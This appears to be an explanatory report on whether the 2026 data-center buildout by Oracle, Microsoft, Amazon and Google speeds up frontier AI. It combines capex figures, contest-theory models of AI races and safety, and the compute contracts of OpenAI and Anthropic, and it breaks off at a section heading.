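# Does the cloud companies' data-center buildout speed up frontier AI?

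## The data-center buildout, its sellers and its buyers

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle own data centers and rent out the computers in them over the internet, a business called cloud computing. In 2026 all four are spending record sums on new data centers for artificial intelligence. Much of that capacity goes to the companies that build the most advanced AI models, above all OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The cloud companies largely present themselves as selling computing power to anyone, but it is an open question whether their building speeds up progress in the most advanced AI, and if so by how much.

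OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, in a data center in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle runs. The training run used more than 100,000 AI chips and was OpenAI's largest up to then, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In a November statement about financing its work for OpenAI, Oracle described Abilene as the place where OpenAI trained Astra. CNA covered the statement in *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*.

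Oracle supplied the machines OpenAI used to build the model. Acceleration by proxy means speeding up frontier AI by supplying those who build it. Whether Oracle accelerated anything here depends on what would have happened without Abilene. OpenAI might have trained a smaller model, or the same model some months later. It might also have rented just as many chips from somebody else, in which case Oracle made no difference.

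Speed matters for safety because much protective work takes calendar time. Testers need weeks or months with a model to find out what it can do and how it fails. Legislatures need years to write rules and staff the offices that enforce them. Researchers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers intend, may need even longer, and nobody knows how long. More compute helps alignment researchers to some extent, since their work also runs on chips, but it helps legislatures much less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists alignment among the large investments behind the model.

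### What a hyperscaler sells

A hyperscaler is a company that runs cloud data centers on the largest scale. In this report, the hyperscalers are Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Microsoft's cloud business is Azure and Amazon's is Amazon Web Services (AWS). Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes Google's accounts as part of its own.

The simplest product hyperscalers sell is a rented machine. Small customers pay by the hour, while large ones sign multi-year contracts that may include a minimum purchase commitment, a clause that makes the buyer pay for an agreed amount of computing power whether or not it uses it. Hyperscalers also sell storage, databases and networking, and they run finished AI models for customers who do not want to manage the machines. Amazon's service for running models, Bedrock, offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai,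 according to the company's third-quarter results (Amazon, 2026).

AWS sold $46.0 billion worth of services in the third quarter of 2026, 39 percent more than a year earlier. Azure's revenue rose 48 percent to $33.2 billion, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*, and Google Cloud's rose 103 percent to $30.7 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. Part of each figure comes from ordinary cloud customers. Amazon's list of new AWS agreements for the quarter includes OpenAI and Meta, but also Verizon, NATO and a Columbia University hospital. AWS sells to many kinds of customers, but a handful of AI companies could still be taking most of the new machines.

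### What an AI data center consists of

An AI data center is a group of large buildings full of servers, the computers that hold the AI chips. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and has begun to sell them. Fast cabling links thousands of servers so they can work on a single calculation. Pumps and chillers remove the heat, and substations or on-site generators supply the power.

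Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here chips, buildings and power equipment. Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on the industry, estimates in *The finances of AI* that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center takes $38 billion in capex and $0.9 billion a year to run. It attributes 60 percent of the total cost of ownership to the servers. Alphabet told investors that about 65 percent of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centers, which last between seven and 40 (quoted in Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). At Microsoft, about 75 percent went on short-lived assets, chiefly processors, up from half in the same quarter of 2025, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社 in *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Most of the money therefore buys equipment that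 lasts no more than about six years, so the hyperscalers must keep spending just to maintain their stock of working machines.

Compute is the computing power of AI chips. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOPs, the arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point that the chips carry out. A stock of chips is easier to count in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed, so a chip 2.5 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.5. Companies mostly describe a whole site by the electric power available to it. A gigawatt is one billion watts, roughly what 750,000 American homes use at one time, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 in *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). Power is only a rough guide to speed, because newer chips perform more operations per watt.

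### How a frontier developer uses compute

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory. Its researchers first experiment by training many smaller models, varying the data or the method, and keeping what works. The final training run then produces the model that the company releases. In the first stage of that run, pre-training, the model predicts what comes next in enormous quantities of text and other data, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch to reduce the error. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens behavior that scored well. Inference, which follows release, is running the trained model to produce answers or carry out work.

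Research compute is the compute used to develop models, including experiments, data generation and training, rather than to serve customers. The two uses overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model produces vast numbers of trial answers, which is inference done for training. Training can also use inference from other models that help supervise it, and Axios reported that Astra was the first OpenAI model trained with significant help of this kind. In March 2026 the first two buildings at Abilene were running both training and inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. Because the same hardware can do both, nobody can tell from the size of a data center how much of it will go into the next model.

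Developers also use experiments to improve algorithmic efficiency, which reduces the compute they need to reach a given level of capability. Extra research compute can therefore lead to both a larger final run and better methods for every run that follows.

### How much the companies are spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect combined capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. The table shows figures Fitzgerald compiled from their results and earnings calls, with CNA's figures for Microsoft's quarter.

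| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October | Spent July–September 2026 | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $78.7bn | +118% |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $51.4bn | +114% |
| Microsoft | over $140bn (estimate) | $170bn | $45.2bn | +30% |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn | $34.9bn | +80% |
| Together | over $640bn | $720–740bn | over $210bn | +84% |

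Microsoft's October forecast is $5 billion lower than its July one. The company blamed late deliveries of capacity from other suppliers and said its underlying plans had not changed. Alphabet and Amazon expect to spend considerably more in 2027.

With Oracle added, capital spending in the latest quarter totaled $230.4 billion, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, which draws on the companies' filings with the US securities regulator. The five companies spent $31.8 billion more than their combined operating cash flow, and only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. Epoch AI had projected in June that the group's spending would begin to exceed its operating cash flow in the third quarter.

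The $210 billion and $230.4 billion totals measure different things, so the difference between them is not Oracle's spending. They differ mainly because of finance leases, long rentals that accounting rules treat much like purchases. Microsoft's $45.2 billion includes finance leases. Its cash payments for property and equipment were $39.4 billion, according to *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026), a market commentary on the website Freedom Bunker. That is a weak source, but the figure fits Microsoft's own account. Microsoft's spending rose 103 percent in a year on the cash measure and 30 percent on the broader one. The company attributed the gap to the delay between receiving goods and paying for them and to a smaller share of finance leases, 财联社 reported. Meta adds its repayments on finance leases to its cash spending, as TradingCenter.it notes in *Azioni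 Meta, ricavi in crescita e cassa negativa*. The Amazon row of the table also mixes measures, since the quarterly figure includes finance leases and the forecast is for cash.

The companies' financial years also differ. Microsoft's starts in July, so its *FY27 Q1* release covers the three months to 30 September 2026, although its $170 billion forecast is for the calendar year. Oracle's starts in June. Oracle expects its capex to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028, according to 聯合新聞網, and plans to have more than 10 gigawatts of capacity by the end of that period.

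Not all of this money is for AI. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's $220 billion also covers robots, semiconductors and satellites. AWS accounted for about 65 percent of Amazon's spending in the quarter, $51.1 billion of $78.7 billion. But capex omits what the companies have promised to buy later. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had yet to begin.

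### Sellers, buyers and the place of Meta

Analysts include Meta in these totals because it buys the same chips on a similar scale, but Meta builds data centers mainly for its own use rather than to sell capacity. In its third-quarter results, it announced what its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called "our first frontier model" (Meta, 2026). If Meta's data centers speed up frontier AI, they do so directly, through its own models. Meta is also a customer of the cloud companies. According to *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, it signed a new agreement with AWS during the quarter, and purchases of cloud capacity are part of the roughly $825 billion it has committed to spend in coming years.

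Excluding Meta, the 2026 spending forecasts total $585 billion to $595 billion, before adding Oracle's spending. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion a gigawatt, that would pay for about 15 gigawatts of AI data centers. The actual capacity must be lower, because the forecasts also cover Amazon's satellites and all the companies' ordinary cloud servers.

Of the four hyperscalers, Oracle comes closest to being purely a supplier. Google develops frontier models itself, and part of Alphabet's capex serves its Gemini models. Microsoft trains a family of models called MAI, which the business journalist 陆 (2026) describes in *微软最新财报出炉*.

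OpenAI and Anthropic are the most important buyers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Comparing that quarter's spending with the cloud companies' $230 billion of capex understates how much equipment Anthropic uses, because the cloud companies pay for a machine up front and collect rent on it for years. A developer's bill for one quarter therefore covers only part of the cost of the equipment it uses.

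Smaller suppliers compete for the same customers. CoreWeave and Lambda in the United States and Nscale in Britain specialize in renting out AI chips. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trains its own Grok models and also supplies compute to others. Nvidia also invests in its customers. It put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and its shares in customers total $99 billion, according to The Next Web (2026).

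### Four links between building and faster AI

For the hyperscalers' building to accelerate frontier AI by proxy, four things have to be true, and different evidence bears on each.

1. The building adds to frontier developers' compute. If the new machines mostly serve banks, hospitals and online shops, a record budget leaves OpenAI and Anthropic little better off.
2. The developers use the added compute to develop models. Chips that answer customers' questions do not train the next model, although the revenue from those answers can pay for chips that do.
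3. More compute yields more capability. The returns could shrink as training runs grow, or progress could come mostly from ideas that need few chips to test.
4. The compute would not have come from elsewhere. Chips that Microsoft does not buy might go to CoreWeave instead, and a developer without a willing landlord might build for itself.

Each step between building data centers and developing frontier models reduces the buildout's contribution, and these reductions multiply. For illustration, if frontier developers receive 40 percent of a year's new capacity and use half of their share for research, 20 percent of the new capacity goes into developing models. If other suppliers would have provided a quarter of that anyway, the hyperscalers' real addition is 15 percent of the new capacity. How much sooner a given capability then arrives depends on how strongly capability responds to compute.

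Spending totals cannot show whether the buildout speeds up frontier AI, partly because demand from AI companies also causes the building. Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, said in 2025 that "we don't build unless we've got orders" (RCR Wireless, *That $30 billion a year Oracle deal?*, 2025). Demand can cause building and building can speed up AI at the same time. For example, an order from OpenAI can lead to a new data center, which then lets OpenAI train a model that it could not otherwise have trained that year. But capital spending and AI capability would rise together even if the hyperscalers were only meeting demand that another supplier was ready to meet.

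## Economic theory: when supplying every competitor speeds up a race

A company that sells compute to OpenAI and Anthropic on the same terms gives neither an advantage over the other, but it can still speed both up. Each developer buys compute to improve its chance of having the best model. When compute becomes cheaper or easier to get, each buys more, partly because it expects its rival to do the same. Their relative positions stay about the same, but if the extra compute yields capability, both reach any given level of capability sooner.

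Economists analyze such rivalries with contest theory. In a contest, several parties spend resources to improve their chances of winning a prize, and the losers do not recover what they spent. Konrad's *Strategy in contests* lists research and development as an example, along with litigation, elections, military conflict and sport. The standard model comes from Gordon Tullock, who used it to study rent-seeking, the effort people put into winning privileges such as a monopoly.

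### The contest model

In the simplest Tullock contest, a rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Here effort can stand for the compute a developer buys. If the prize is worth V, each unit of compute costs c and rival i buys Gᵢ units, its expected gain is

V × Gᵢ / (total compute bought by all rivals) − c × Gᵢ.

Each rival keeps buying until one more unit would add no more to its expected winnings than the unit's cost, c. With two rivals, one more unit adds V × Gⱼ / (Gᵢ + Gⱼ)², where Gⱼ is what the other has bought. Equal rivals buy the same amount, G, so this simplifies to V/(4G), and setting it equal to c gives G = V/(4c). In *The theory of contests*, Corchón derives the general result that each of n equal rivals buys (n−1)V/(n²c). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no rival can do better by changing its own choice alone.

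Suppose the prize is worth 100 and compute costs 2 a unit. Each of two rivals buys 12.5 units, pays 25 and wins half the time. If the price fell to 1 and only one rival reacted, it would buy 22.9 units and win 65 percent of the time. But both react, and they settle at 25 units each. Each still pays 25 and wins half the time, but has twice as much compute.

The price cut benefits neither rival, since each expects to gain 25 at either price (half of the prize, less the 25 it spends). The seller takes in 50 at either price but has to supply twice as many machines at the lower one. In this model, a lone seller would therefore have no reason to cut the price, but a seller with competitors might have to.

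A shortage has much the same effect as a high price. If compute costs 1 a unit but the seller can deliver only 12.5 units to each rival, each will buy all it can get. Doubling deliveries doubles each rival's compute. The rivals do better during the shortage, because each spends only 12.5 and still has even odds of winning. Neither would give up chips on its own, since the other would then pull ahead.

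The table adds a case in which only developer A gets the lower price, using Corchón's formula for rivals with unequal costs.

| Price for A | Price for B | A's compute | B's compute | Total compute | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |

A discount for A alone raises total compute by a third, while a discount for both doubles it. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) proves more generally that total effort falls when any contestant's unit cost rises. Giving all customers the same discount may be fair to them, but in this example it also produces the most compute.

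The number of rivals also matters. At a price of 1, adding a third equal rival would cut each rival's purchases from 25 units to 22.2 but raise the total from 50 to 66.7. A seller whose terms let a new developer enter the race can therefore increase total effort while slightly slowing each existing developer.

Spending stays constant after a price cut only because the basic model fixes the prize. Better AI models are probably worth more to customers, so the prize may grow with the rivals' combined effort, a case Corchón also covers. If each unit of compute adds 0.5 to the value of the prize, the rivals behave as though compute cost 0.5 less per unit. A price cut from 2 to 1 then lowers the effective price from 1.5 to 0.5. Each rival buys 50 units instead of 16.7, and its spending rises from 33.3 to 50. Cheaper compute would speed up such a race more than the basic model suggests.

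### From more compute to earlier models

The basic model covers who wins but not when. It can be used to study speed only by assuming that greater effort brings the prize forward, as in economists' models of patent races, where companies compete to be the first to make an invention. *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) connects the two kinds of model.

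Capability probably does not rise in proportion to compute. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modeled a contest in which developers buy compute at a unit price and a system's performance rises with compute raised to some power. If that power is one half and safety is left out, halving the price still doubles each developer's compute but raises performance by only 41 percent. They chose this form because experiments had found that neural network performance tends to scale with compute in this way.

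*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes a similar assumption about the pace of research, under which a lab needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast at a given level of capability. The labs race from an AI system that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing labs take 18 months. They would take 69 months if they all followed a common rule on how much compute to put into research, chosen to serve their joint interest.

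Installed compute doubles every six months in both of Gan's cases, so AI can progress at very different speeds with the same data centers, depending on how hard the labs compete. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that racing labs would put half their compute into research. The numbers illustrate how rivalry could matter and are not a forecast. They also cannot show what the suppliers contribute, because Gan assumes the growth in compute.

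*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to a maximum speed. Development has no direct cost in the model, so the price of compute plays no role. The firms are more likely to hold back when progress on safety is faster, the danger is greater, or they put more weight on the future. A supplier could matter in this model only by raising the maximum speed, which would make no difference while the firms chose to pause.

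### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety precautions between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. Here e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

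Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety a little raises its chance of winning, and it gains more when μ is small, because the teams' capabilities are then close together. But it also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which with n equal teams is one case in n. Balancing the gain against the risk, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that number is above 1. If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent, while five teams each choose 0.2 and the chance is 80 percent.

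The risk is higher when teams know about capabilities. In the two-team example, it rises to 67 percent, whether each team knows only its own capability or both capabilities are public. Adding teams also increases the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

In this model, capability is a matter of luck and cannot be bought. The first team is the one with the highest score, and nothing determines when any team finishes, so the model does not show that selling compute speeds up AI. It does have implications for how a supplier might affect safety, which depend on which teams the compute helps. If new data centers raised every team's capability by the same amount, the gaps between teams would stay the same and so would their precautions. If the data centers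 helped weaker teams catch up, or let new teams enter, then in most versions of the model teams would take fewer precautions and the danger would rise. If they mainly helped the leader, its larger lead would let it take more precautions.

Jensen and colleagues add a compute supplier to this kind of race. In their model, developers divide the compute they buy between performance and safety, and a more capable system may be harder to make safe. When the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely only if this difficulty grows fast enough as performance improves. In their typical example, both safety and performance scale with the square root of compute. Cheaper compute then raises the risk of disaster if a 1 percent gain in performance lowers safety by more than 1 percent, and reduces the risk if it lowers safety by less, but nobody knows which case applies to frontier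 AI.

A seller could also favor one developer. Jensen and colleagues found that a very large discount for one developer makes a safe outcome almost certain in their model, because its rivals cannot keep up and it can afford to spend on safety. A modest discount can make things worse, since rivals may cut corners to stay in the race. They got these results by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, not by proof. Their seller also sets prices to improve safety, whereas a hyperscaler sets them mainly to make money.

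### Fixed chip output

The argument for acceleration depends on hyperscalers' new data centers adding to the world's compute. Even hyperscalers that design their own chips rely on outside factories, called foundries, to make them, and on other companies for fast memory. If those suppliers are already producing all they can, a hyperscaler's order only moves chips from one buyer to another.

Suppose the two developers in the contest model can get no more than 25 units between them. With a prize of 100, they bid the price up to 2 per unit and buy 12.5 each. If the prize doubles to 200, they bid the price up to 4 and still buy 12.5 each. The extra money goes to the owners of the scarce machines, and neither developer moves any faster.

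But chip output is fixed only in the short run. A chipmaker may hesitate to build a plant that takes years to finish and would lose money if demand faded. A firm order removes part of the risk, and a prepayment also supplies part of the cash. Orders that hyperscalers place in 2026 may add little compute that year but much more a few years later. How much they add depends on whether the chipmakers would have expanded anyway.

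Who gets the chips also matters when output is fixed. Moving a chip from a bank to Anthropic speeds up frontier AI, but moving one from Anthropic to OpenAI may not. Gan cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), who show that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more competitors shifts those resources toward speed. If chips are waiting for buildings and electric power, a new data center also adds working compute, even if chip output stays the same.

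### Demand as the cause of the building

Another objection is that the buildout is an effect of the race, not its cause. AI companies expect large profits, so they order compute, and the cloud companies build data centers to supply it.

The model gives some support to this. With a fixed prize, each developer's spending does not depend on the price of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic now spends more than 20 times as much on compute in a quarter as it did in all of 2023. In the basic model, cheaper compute could not cause a rise like that. Only a larger prize could or, for a developer short of money, more cash. Cheaper compute can raise spending in the version where the prize grows with total effort, but in that version's example spending rose by only half.

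A larger prize leads developers to order more compute, but they get more only if sellers can build more. When the prize in the example doubles from 100 to 200 and sellers can expand at a constant price of 2, total compute rises from 25 units to 50. When sellers cannot expand, total compute stays at 25 units and the price doubles to 4, so developers pay twice as much for the same compute.

Sellers have more independent influence when they build ahead of demand. A company that starts construction before it has a customer can shorten a later customer's wait, and it may offer low prices to fill the space. A company that waits for a signed contract, as Oracle has said it does, still chooses how quickly to build and on what terms.

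### Replacement by another seller

Suppose Oracle had declined to supply OpenAI. If Microsoft or CoreWeave had then offered the same machines at the same price on the same day, Oracle's refusal would have changed nothing. This argument, called the replacement objection, holds only if the machines, the price and the date would all have been the same.

A more expensive substitute only partly replaces the original supply. At a price of 1, each of the two rivals buys 25 units. If the next-best seller charges them 1.25, each buys 20, a fifth less. A developer that waits six months for its new supplier also goes without that compute in the meantime. The replacement may also be split among several small clusters of chips in different places, which are worth less than one large cluster to a developer that wants to run a single calculation across all the chips.

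The objection is much stronger for one seller than for all four hyperscalers together. If Oracle alone withdrew, three larger companies could take over its customers and buy some of the chips it had ordered. If all four withdrew, the remaining sellers would have to find hundreds of billions of dollars and a great deal of electric power. Each hyperscaler may therefore be right that its own withdrawal would change little, even if the four together make a large difference. A rule that applied to all four would have more effect than one company's decision to stop.

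Whether other firms could replace the hyperscalers also matters for the reply to the fixed-supply objection. If it takes large, creditworthy buyers to persuade chipmakers to build new plants, smaller sellers could not easily replace the hyperscalers. They could do so more easily if chipmakers would expand for any buyer.

### Sellers that invest in their customers

In the theory so far, rivals can afford as much compute as they want. Young companies often can't, even when the purchase would pay off on average, because lenders are reluctant to finance a race that the borrower may lose.

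Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100, and compute costs 1 per unit. Without cash limits, each would buy 25 units. If developer A has only 10 to spend, it buys 10 units, and developer B, facing a weaker opponent, buys 21.6. Now the seller invests 15 in A in return for shares. A can then buy 25 units, and B responds by raising its purchases to 25. Total compute rises from 31.6 units to 50. A buys 15 of the additional units, and B buys the other 3.4 even though it received no money.

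The seller gets its 15 back as revenue when A buys the compute. Its cost is what it spends on supplying the extra machines, and it keeps the shares. This can make the investment attractive to the seller when it would not be to a bank. Nvidia's investment in OpenAI has this structure, since OpenAI runs its models on Nvidia's chips. Jensen and colleagues give OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft as an example of a subsidy from a cloud provider.

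The replacement objection also applies to money. If other investors would have put in the same 15 on similar terms, the seller's investment only changes who owns the shares. The investment speeds up the race to the extent that the customer could not have raised the money elsewhere, or not as soon.

A minimum purchase commitment affects a developer's choices differently, because the developer must pay for the agreed amount of compute whether or not it uses it. Up to that amount, an extra experiment costs almost nothing, so the developer has a strong reason to use the machines, though it might use them to serve customers rather than to do research.

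### What would have to be measured

The fixed-supply objection depends on how chipmakers respond to orders. Testing it would require knowing whether foundries and memory makers expanded after hyperscalers committed to buy, and whether their contracts tied new plants to those commitments. The objection would be stronger if chip prices rose while output stayed flat, and weaker if output rose after large prepayments and the chipmakers had not already planned the expansion.

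One way to check for reverse causation is to compare the date a seller began construction with the date a developer signed for the capacity. It would also help to know whether developers had turned down research projects or customers for lack of compute, because a developer with idle machines would not have gone faster with more of them.

The replacement objection depends on how long a developer that loses a supplier takes to find another, how much more it pays, and how much of the lost compute it recovers. For investments, it depends on what other investors were offering at the time.

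Finally, one would need to know what developers do with extra compute and how much capability it produces. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) lists research compute, inference use, idle capacity and capability progress among the quantities to track. Even the developers may lack good figures. According to the same paper, Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool rather than by workload, and its estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety relies on best-effort labels for one week.

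Compute's effect on progress is easiest to see when a developer gains or loses compute for reasons unrelated to its own prospects, such as a late delivery or a power failure. Comparing compute with progress over time would not be enough to isolate that effect, because expected profits drive both.

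## Contracts and company filings: who has been promised the capacity

Much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to buy has not been built yet, but their contracts show who has a claim on the new data centers, for how long, and what the buyer owes if its plans change. The contracts help show whether the hyperscalers are building for frontier developers or mainly for other customers such as banks, hospitals and shops.

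Anthropic has published far more than OpenAI. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October and amended on 2 and 10 November, is the prospectus that US law required before the company could sell shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so its figures deserve more trust than those in a press release. OpenAI is still private and has put off its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Evidence on OpenAI's contracts comes from its suppliers' announcements and press reports, which usually give a headline sum without the terms.

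### Stargate and Oracle's contract with OpenAI

Stargate is OpenAI's program for building data centers in the United States. OpenAI announced it in January 2025 with Oracle, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. They said they intended to spend $500 billion over four years. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes Stargate as a plan whose costs the four partners expect to share. The $500 billion was not a contractual commitment, and OpenAI has since signed separate agreements for individual sites.

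Abilene was the first site. In July 2025 OpenAI and Oracle agreed to develop another 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, and two months later they named Shackelford County in Texas and Doña Ana County in New Mexico among the locations. The same month, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of compute from Oracle over roughly five years, starting in 2027. The companies have not published the contract, so the sum and the term come from press reports.

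If the reported sum covers the 4.5 gigawatts, OpenAI will pay Oracle about $13 billion a year for each gigawatt, or $67 billion over five years. By Epoch AI's cost figures, building a typical gigawatt and running it for five years costs $42.5 billion. Oracle would therefore recover its costs within the contract, with some money left for interest and profit. This helps explain why Oracle waits for orders before it builds. It also means that Oracle's investors and lenders depend on OpenAI being able to pay.

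Investors have worried about how Oracle would pay for its data centers. In November 2026 Oracle raised $20 billion, about half in stock and half in debt, CNA reported. On 20 November it posted on X that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI" (Dina 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). The funding includes credit from Oracle's equipment suppliers, known as vendor financing. Oracle does not expect positive free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, until the second half of its 2028 financial year, which starts in December 2027.

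Oracle wrote the post to reassure investors and did not mention the contract's value or how much capacity it had delivered. It described Abilene, "where Astra-6 was trained," as nearly complete. It said that Shackelford, its next gigawatt-scale campus, had all its permits and that the handover of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin machines was on track for the coming weeks. Of all the contracts in this section, Oracle's work at Abilene has the clearest link to frontier AI, because the supplier has named the site, the customer and the model. The evidence for the further 4.5 gigawatts is weaker, because Shackelford's new machines had not yet been handed over to OpenAI in late November.

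### OpenAI's other suppliers

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier until January 2025. That October, Microsoft announced that OpenAI had agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, without giving an end date. Three months later, it told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent, or roughly $280 billion, of its $625 billion in commercial contracts still to be fulfilled, which cover all of Microsoft's commercial products, including office software.

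Amazon announced a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with OpenAI in November 2025. In February 2026 the companies added $100 billion over eight years, and OpenAI agreed to use about two gigawatts of capacity built on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. OpenAI has listed Google Cloud among its suppliers since 2025, but neither company has announced the value or length of their agreement.

| Supplier to OpenAI | Sum | Term | Basis |
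|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | about $300bn | about five years from 2027 | press reports |
| Microsoft | $250bn | no end date given | announcement, October 2025 |
| Amazon | $38bn, then a further $100bn | seven years, then eight years | announcements, November 2025 and February 2026 |
| Google | no public figure | no public term | OpenAI's list of suppliers |
| SB Energy | no public figure | 20 years | announcement, August 2026 |

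OpenAI's published and reported commitments to Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon add up to $688 billion. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of that OpenAI would owe if it used less compute than planned.

SB Energy, part of SoftBank, is the only supplier in the table that is not a hyperscaler. OpenAI has leased a campus that SB Energy is building on the site of a former uranium processing plant in Ohio (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). OpenAI says at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure will support the site, though the computers may draw less. SB Energy plans to build a $33 billion power plant there and will own and operate the campus.

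The Ohio lease is evidence on the replacement objection. OpenAI found 10 gigawatts without a hyperscaler, but it needed Nvidia to guarantee the first 4.25 gigawatts of data center capacity. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses, up to $105 billion, if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant appears. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and construction to continue through 2032. A developer can replace a hyperscaler this way only if it can wait about two years for the first capacity and a company with a very large balance sheet will guarantee the lease.

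### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic's prospectus gives much more detail. The table follows the list in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which is based on the 26 October version of the prospectus. A material breach is a serious failure to honor a contract.

| Supplier to Anthropic | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's TPUs) | about $161.2bn in rent | five-year leases; some capacity from 2026, more from 2027 | only after a default |
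| SpaceXAI (Nvidia GPUs) | up to $120.5bn | into 2029 | on 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Google (TPUs) | at least $114.5bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | only if Google commits a material breach and does not fix it |
| Amazon (AWS, including Trainium) | at least $110bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | only if Amazon commits a material breach and does not fix it |
| Microsoft (Azure, with Nvidia GPUs) | at least $44.9bn | November 2026 to May 2033 | after an unfixed material breach, or for capacity Microsoft does not deliver |
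| Nscale (Nvidia GPUs) | up to $44.6bn | into 2033 | after missed delivery or availability targets, or an unfixed material breach |
| Lambda (Nvidia GPUs) | about $41.3bn | into 2034 | $34.9bn of it if Lambda does not secure its building lease in time; otherwise after a breach or missed delivery dates |
| AMD (its own GPUs) | over $20bn expected, with no fixed sum | first capacity in 2027 | only after an unfixed material breach |
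| Google and other TPU providers | $125–150bn, estimated | delivery from 2028 to 2031 | no exit terms disclosed |
| Total | about $782–807bn | 2026 to 2036 | |

Anthropic's agreements with Amazon and Google contain minimum purchase commitments. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that if Anthropic used only $90 billion of AWS services by April 2036, it would still owe Amazon the other $20 billion. By contrast, the $120.5 billion in the SpaceXAI deal is the most Anthropic could pay, and Anthropic can end the arrangement with three months' notice from early 2027.

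### Adding up minimums, caps and estimates

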